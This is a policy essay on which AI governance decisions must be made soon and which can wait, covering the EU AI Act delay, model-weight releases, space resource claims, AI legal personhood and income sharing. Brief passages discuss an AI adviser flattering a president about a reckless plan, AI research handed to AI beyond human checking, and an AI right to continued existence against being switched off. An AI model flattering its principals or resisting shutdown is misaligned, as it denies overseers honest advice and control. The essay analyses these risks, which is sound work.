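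A bargain between rivals can depend on nobody knowing who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning a race to superintelligence and taking everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it should prefer a guaranteed 20% share. The average is the same, but the first fifth of an enormous fortune is worth much more to a country than the last fifth. Its rival has a similar reason to accept a guaranteed 80%. Once one of them has won, it has nothing to gain from sharing, so waiting to learn who wins removes the chance of a bargain. Option value is usually a reason to wait for more information, but here it is a reason to act early. The bargain is worth something only if the winner keeps its word, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such a promise would be very hard to make credible.

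Early work can also affect what help people get from AI, and when. Officials whose security rules bar them from the best models won't get superintelligent advice in a crisis. An AI adviser trained to please might tell a president that a reckless plan is sound, when one trained differently would point out the flaws. If only the heads of a few companies have access to the best advice, they will become more powerful and no one else will be better informed. So even someone who wants to leave the hard questions to AI has to help decide soon how the advisers behave and who can use them.

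Better advice also helps more with predicting a policy's effects than with settling conflicts of interest. An AI economist might predict very accurately what a tax on AI companies would do to wages and investment, but the companies and the people who would receive the money would still want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI negotiators will find deals that people miss. They may, but a deal still has to leave both sides better off than holding out. Where the obstacle is a conflict of interest, a legislature that waits for better advice may face the same vote later, with a more powerful lobby against it.

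### Rules that buy time

An interim rule can make waiting safer by lowering q. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a while or without wide approval. This would leave open the question of who should own the stars, prevent anyone from deciding it by getting there first, and give people time to consult better AI. The agreement needs to be in force before anyone is ready to launch.

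Sunset clauses, like the American one on germline editing, make a rule expire unless legislators renew it. They address a different risk, that a hasty rule becomes permanent through neglect. They don't always work as intended. After September 11, 2001, the US Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set a number of them to expire at the end of 2005. It later made most of these permanent and repeatedly extended the others, which lapsed in 2020. Sunset clauses also create new deadlines. A parliament that passed ten three-year emergency AI laws in one year would have to consider all ten renewals at around the same time, so it would do better to stagger the expiry dates.

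In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to take a stated step if AI reaches a stated capability, rather than on a set date. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. For example, a developer might promise that if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it would not release the model without safeguards that reliably prevent this. People who expect that ability next year and people who expect it in thirty years can both sign, since the promise requires little of them until the condition is met.

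It can be hard to recognise the condition and to be ready when it comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that people agree beforehand on a trigger point for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers, because otherwise each advance may seem too small to justify a response. But even Anthropic's staff find such automation hard to measure, so people could argue for months about whether the figure was 40% or 60%. And if the promised response is a new inspectorate, someone has to start hiring inspectors years before the trigger.

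### Europe's sixteen months

The European Union has tried both kinds of date. Its AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people for loans. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, explaining that member states had been slow to carry out the law and that companies needed time to adapt.

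The Commission's first version was close to an if-then commitment. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*, the requirements would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that companies had adequate support for complying, or twelve months after for AI built into products such as medical devices. The proposal also set latest possible dates, which for stand-alone systems was 2 December 2027. In March 2026, committees of the European Parliament rejected the trigger by 101 votes to 9 and sought fixed dates instead, because the trigger left companies too uncertain, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*.

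The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set fixed dates for AI Act rules that had been due to start earlier. It delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed the 2027 date as the latest possible start for stand-alone systems, so fixing it removed the chance that those rules would start sooner. Jordan Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the 2027 date still stood at the end of November 2026.

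Even this postponement had to meet a deadline, and the new regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the old requirements would have applied. If the negotiations had taken another week, companies would have been legally bound by rules that still lacked finished technical standards and, in some countries, an authority to enforce them.

Europe gains mostly preparation from the delay, and little knowledge about whether the rules are right. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels has only given itself more time and left the main problems alone. Other critics, quoted by Euronews, see the change as deregulation for the benefit of large technology companies. Both objections have some force. The sixteen-month delay is worth more if someone uses it to find out whether the requirements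 work, and meanwhile job applicants and borrowers go without the protection.

The delay also has a permanent downside, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A firm with a dubious hiring tool therefore has a reason to launch it by November 2027. The exemption may not last long in practice, because companies redesign AI products much more often than lifts or boilers, but regulators will have to decide which updates count as significant.

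The same regulation shows that legislators can postpone one decision while hurrying another. It adds a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material. The ban was to apply from December 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the law's final approval. People were already using such systems widely, and legislators didn't need another year of evidence to decide to ban them.

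## Which decisions are forced and which can wait

Governments that have to hurry some decisions about AI and postpone others, as the European Union did, can sort them by asking four questions about each. Does the decision become urgent once a few actors have a capability, or only once its use has spread? Can one country, company or criminal force the decision on everyone else? Which option disappears if nobody decides? Would an interim rule keep that option open?

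The table applies these questions to ten decisions, assuming that capabilities keep growing fast. A decision counts as forced if its deadline could well fall within about ten years.

| Decision | Triggered by | Who can force it alone | Option lost by waiting | Would an interim rule hold it open? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing AI research over to AI | Possession | One AI company | People who understand new models well enough to check them | Yes, if it binds every leading company | Forced |
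| Releasing the weights of a dangerous model | Possession | Any developer that has one | Keeping the model from people who would misuse it | Yes, until the first release | Forced |
| Defences against engineered pathogens | Possession | One attacker | Being ready for the first attack | No, somebody has to build them | Forced |
| Military use of autonomous weapons | Possession | One large military | Limits that precede huge arsenals | Partly | Forced |
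| Limits on who may command powerful AI | Spread within one government | A head of government | Soldiers and officials who can refuse an order | Yes, if it comes first | Forced |
| Claims to resources in space | Possession | One country or company | Sharing the best sites | Yes | Interim rule soon, the rest later |
| Legal standing for AI systems | Spread | One state that grants it | Changing course cheaply | Yes | Interim rule soon, the rest later |
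| Sharing income if work is automated | Spread | Nobody | Voters' power to insist on a share | Partly | Can wait, if power stays dispersed |
| Approval of AI in medicine | Spread | Nobody | None, though patients may lose by the delay | Yes, through trials | Can wait |
| AI in schools | Spread | Nobody | None for the school | Yes, year by year | Can wait |

### The clearer cases

The decision to release a model's weights has the strictest deadline. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They released the weights after concluding that even this version was below the company's threshold for high risk. No American law required the test. Holding a model back may give defenders only a few extra months, and developers face the same decision with the next model.

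Nobody knows when defences against pathogens will be needed. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards may delay an attack, but people still need protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and screening of DNA orders in place before one happens. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the federal policy on DNA screening, and they missed the deadline. Much of this preparation would also help against a natural epidemic, so a government that starts too early loses little.

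States can no longer agree on limits to autonomous weapons before anyone has them. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can steer themselves to a target after losing contact with the pilot. But states can still set limits before anyone has millions of such weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN committee to continue work towards an agreement, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia.

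Limits on who may command powerful AI are harder to classify. A leader with an obedient model still needs soldiers and officials until AI has replaced enough of them, which could take decades. But the danger arises as soon as one government has replaced them, because nobody there could then refuse an illegal order. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to work out in advance what an AI system should do if a president's order may conflict with the constitution. American law has recently moved the other way, since the appeals court in the Pentagon case treated a supplier's influence over its own models as a security risk. Leaders will be less willing to accept limits once they have the power, so this decision is forced even if the danger is some way off.

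Decisions about AI in medicine can wait, though delay can lead to avoidable deaths. Delaware made clear in April 2026 that a nonhuman entity can't hold a licence as a doctor or nurse, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Utah started a pilot in January 2026 that lets an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor. Either state can reverse its decision next year. If an AI system would save 500 lives a year, each year of delay means 500 more deaths. Once a tool has done well in trials, those deaths may no longer be acceptable, but the state can still approve the tool at any time.

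Schools can revise their policies every summer. An Ohio law of June 2025 requires all public schools to have an AI policy, according to Recording Law's *Ohio AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*. Statehouse News Bureau's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the state's legislators had dozens more AI bills before them, including one to change educational standards, and that several had stalled. A bad policy can do lasting harm to particular children, because they go through each school year only once, but the school can still adopt a better one.

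### Who does the research

The decision to hand AI research over to AI is more contested. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI being able to do the research and companies letting it. Even if AI could match human researchers at the same cost, regulation or slow adoption might keep people in the job. A company could also reverse the decision and put people back in charge if a model's experiments started to go wrong.

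Once people hand AI development over to AI systems, taking it back gets harder with time. Suppose a new generation of models takes four months to develop and people step back for two years. They would return to a system six generations newer than the last one they designed, and perhaps nobody would have read its code. They would also have lost their bargaining power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers could together refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but this threat works only while companies need them.

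One company can start this process, and its rivals then have a strong reason to follow. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to give the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials therefore learn something about the handover, but the law doesn't let them delay it. A rule that people must approve each new training run would keep more of the option open, if they understood what they were approving. The decision is forced because a company loses that understanding by waiting.

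### Claims within the Solar System and beyond it

States face two decisions about space with very different deadlines: who may take resources within the Solar System, and whether anyone may send probes to settle other stars.

The first is already under way. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming the Moon or an asteroid as territory. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have nevertheless passed laws that let companies own what they extract there, and Russia has criticised this approach. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, a UN working group is drafting recommended principles on space resources and hopes for consensus by 2027. Recommendations may not restrain anyone for long. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty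 Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, consider even the treaty aspirational and weak.

The case for settling claims early rests mainly on energy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that collected one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would have more than 100,000 times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It could dominate everyone else economically without a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and remains powerful largely because of that land. A reader of the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guessed that somebody might start building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun in 10 to 35 years.

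Present abilities in space suggest a later deadline for dividing the asteroids. In 2023 an American mission costing over a billion dollars brought back about 120 grams of an asteroid. Nobody will take control of the asteroids until robots can build mines and factories in space, so the deadline depends heavily on the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse predict. Growth on Earth could also settle the balance of power before then. Forethought's paper tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Dividing the asteroids fairly would then do little to restore the balance.

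MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that restrictions could take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. How soon that happens depends on what counts as the space economy. The Space Foundation, an American nonprofit, put it at $613 billion in 2024, including services such as satellite television and navigation. That was already a little over half of 1% of world output. A trigger based on tonnes mined or energy collected would be reached much later and would track the danger better.

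Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* notes that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely, according to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. But *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes interstellar missions as still only concepts. One of them, Breakthrough Starshot, would use a laser to push tiny probes towards Alpha Centauri.

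A temporary ban would have to specify which probes it covers. Seven objects are already on their way out of the Solar System, according to ISSI's *Introduction & Bibliography*, and none will colonize anything. The ban could allow probes that only take measurements and forbid those that can build things and copy themselves.

Societies would lose almost nothing under such a ban. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes would need 30 billion years to get to most of the reachable galaxies, so a ten-year delay would lengthen the journey by one part in three billion. Breaking the ban secretly would also be difficult at first, because accelerating a single kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as the whole world uses in about eight hours. It would be much easier for anyone who already had a large industry in space, so enforcing the ban depends on what states agree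 about resources closer to Earth.

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that states may find it easiest to agree on questions that aren't urgent, such as settlement beyond the Solar System. They could therefore include a temporary ban on such settlement in their next agreement, while no business would be harmed by it. Claims within the Solar System are more urgent and more difficult. An interim rule could let companies own what they mine but limit exclusive rights to a site to ten years. States could then wait to decide how to divide the Solar System permanently until they know whether space industry is about to grow rapidly.

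### Whether numbers will settle the standing of AI

A company is a legal person for practical reasons, so that it can own property and be sued for its debts, whereas people have rights because of what they are. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) calls the company's kind of personhood juristic and the human kind natural, and opposes both for AI. Growing numbers of AI systems could make it harder to decide whether to grant either kind, but they push the two decisions in opposite directions.

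Juristic personhood is the closer of the two. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), John Nay, who runs an AI company, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, describe a new type of firm that an AI agent would manage. The firm could own property, take on debts, and sue and be sued. Its owner would have to give it enough capital but would otherwise seldom be liable for its debts. Officials could suspend any of these firms, and the trial would end after 30 months. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would help run the scheme wrote the plan with the founder of the company building it.

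Delaware's legislature will probably receive the bill in 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). Supporters say the state can't wait, because AI agents are already doing business and nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong. Legislators elsewhere also want to decide early, but they want to rule out AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that prohibit it. Ohio's *House Bill 469* would do the same and also declare AI nonsentient. Its sponsor told News From The States that he wanted a clear line before AI becomes fully part of daily life. James (2026) reports a similar proposal in Kentucky, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

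American states usually recognise companies formed in other states, so if Delaware made its scheme permanent, the other 49 would have to decide how to treat AI-run firms that trade with their residents. Delaware would also find it hard to end the scheme later. It has more than two million companies, whose taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion, about a third of its revenue. If half a million AI-run firms paid the same average, roughly $1,000 each, they would supply about 8% of the state's revenue, and legislators would hesitate to abolish them.

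Half a million is plausible because AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank on the consequences. Suppose a business has $5 million and runs fifty agents. If it is one company, anyone an agent harms can claim against the whole $5 million. If the owner splits it into fifty equal companies, that person can claim against only $100,000. All fifty may run on the same model, so a single defect could bankrupt them together. Rules that work for a trial with fifty firms may therefore fail for fifty thousand, and by then the owners would have a lot to lose from changing them. Delaware's 30-month limit is useful only if the firms have to close or convert when it ends.

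Natural personhood raises the opposite worry, that large numbers will make people refuse rights to AI systems that deserve them. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median estimate of the chance that someone would create one was 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Assuming the first arrived by 2040, the median expert thought that within five years such systems could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably included too many people who take the subject seriously. But even if the number of systems grew much more slowly, courts would have little time to decide the first case before there were a million.

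Courts have faced a smaller version of this problem with animals. In *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future* (2025), the philosopher Jeff Sebo discusses failed attempts in New York to win legal personhood for two chimpanzees and an elephant named Happy. Many people resisted because they feared a slippery slope. That fear would be much stronger with AI, because a judge who recognises one system might be recognising a million copies of it.

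Rights don't always become harder to honor as the number of systems grows, however. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that continued existence would be a fundamental right of any AI system that was truly a person. A company might run ten million copies of a model by day and two million at night. If every copy had a right to keep running, the company couldn't switch off eight million of them each evening. A right to have the model preserved would only require the company to store one file. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storing the weights costs little and leaves the question open, since a company can restart a stored model but not a deleted one.

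At the other extreme, states should wait a long time before deciding whether to give AI systems the vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a vote for every copy would give most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. A legislature could hardly take those votes back, because the new voters would be the majority.

There is also a case for granting AI some rights before anyone knows whether it is conscious. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect human-level AI to have goals that conflict with people's, and fear this could lead to violence. They argue that AI systems that could own property and make contracts would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Hoel and Aguirre, however, think granting almost any right would start a slide towards AI disempowering people. Both arguments mostly concern AI far more independent than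 today's. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) concludes that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, that none has to, and that all should hold off for now.

Growing numbers of AI systems could therefore make the question much harder to settle, but not impossible. The European Union banned bare battery cages for laying hens in 1999, even though its farmers kept hundreds of millions of birds. But it gave farmers until 2012 to comply, and most of the hens gained nothing for 13 years. If AI systems can suffer, a long delay would harm them in the same way. Caviola and Saad's experts leaned slightly towards thinking it would be good to ban creating such systems until 2040, which would avoid that harm if the ban worked. States can decide on a permanent answer later, but they need expiry dates for AI-run firms and rules on preserving models before the number of AI systems grows.

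### Sharing the income

A parliament can raise taxes and pay benefits in any year, so sharing the income from automated work looks easy to postpone. A scheme would also be hard to design now, because AI has so far changed employment at too few firms for anyone to say which workers will need money, or how much.

The argument for deciding early is that people may have less power later. Workers have influence because they can strike and because governments depend on taxes on their wages. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this influence just when they needed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that most income would then go to the owners of capital and land, which are already shared much less equally than income.

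Governments would have some warning. In the United States, individual income tax and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so a collapse in wages would open a budget gap that Congress could hardly ignore. Under a 2025 law, the government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. That is too little to live on, but a later Congress could pay much more into the same accounts.

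The decision can therefore wait as long as voters can still force a government to act. If one leader or company gains control of the most powerful AI first, voters may never get to decide.

### How many fall within one decade

Suppose AI brings a century of technical progress in ten years. A decision has to be made within that decade if its main option would probably disappear before the decade ends. Under the crowding argument, industry also speeds up, and options close soon after capabilities arrive. Under the slow-diffusion view, AI takes about twenty years to spread through governments and businesses. This section uses the assumption most favourable to the refusal view, that every developer agrees not to build AI that can do AI research without human help, and keeps that agreement.

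| Decision | Crowding argument | Slow-diffusion view | Refusal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Releasing dangerous weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pathogen defences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Command of powerful AI | Yes | No | No |
| Claims in space | Yes | No | No |
| Legal standing for AI | Yes | No | No |
| Sharing income | Yes | No | No |
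| AI in medicine | No | No | No |
| AI in schools | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** | **4** |

The same four decisions are forced on every view. Three concern abilities that AI systems already have or may soon have, and the fourth is the decision about AI research that the broad refusal itself requires. Decisions about medicine and schools can wait, because a regulator or a head teacher can still decide later if a faster model comes out.

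The other four depend on assumptions that could be wrong. If research speeds up but industry doesn't, claims in space drop out of the count of crowded decisions. If limits on command hold, sharing income can wait too, which leaves six. On the slow-diffusion view, if AI cut the delay in its own adoption from twenty years to ten, decisions about command, legal standing and income would all fall at about the end of the decade, and the count would rise to seven. How fast AI is adopted and industry speeds up therefore matters more than which view a person starts from.

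The refusal count is the most fragile. If the agreement collapsed in the seventh year, societies could face all four of the other decisions in the last three years. If states could manage only narrow refusals, the count would go back to eight, though refusing may take less time than designing a full set of rules.

These ten decisions are not a random sample. If the list included copyright, planning permission and tax forms, a much smaller share of the decisions would be forced. The ten also differ in size. A health service makes hundreds of separate decisions about AI in medicine, while a ban on settling the stars might take up one clause of a treaty.

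Even so, the difference between four decisions and eight matters to the people who have to do the work. If each decision takes five years to settle, governments facing eight in a decade will have an average of four under way at once, compared with two if they face only four.
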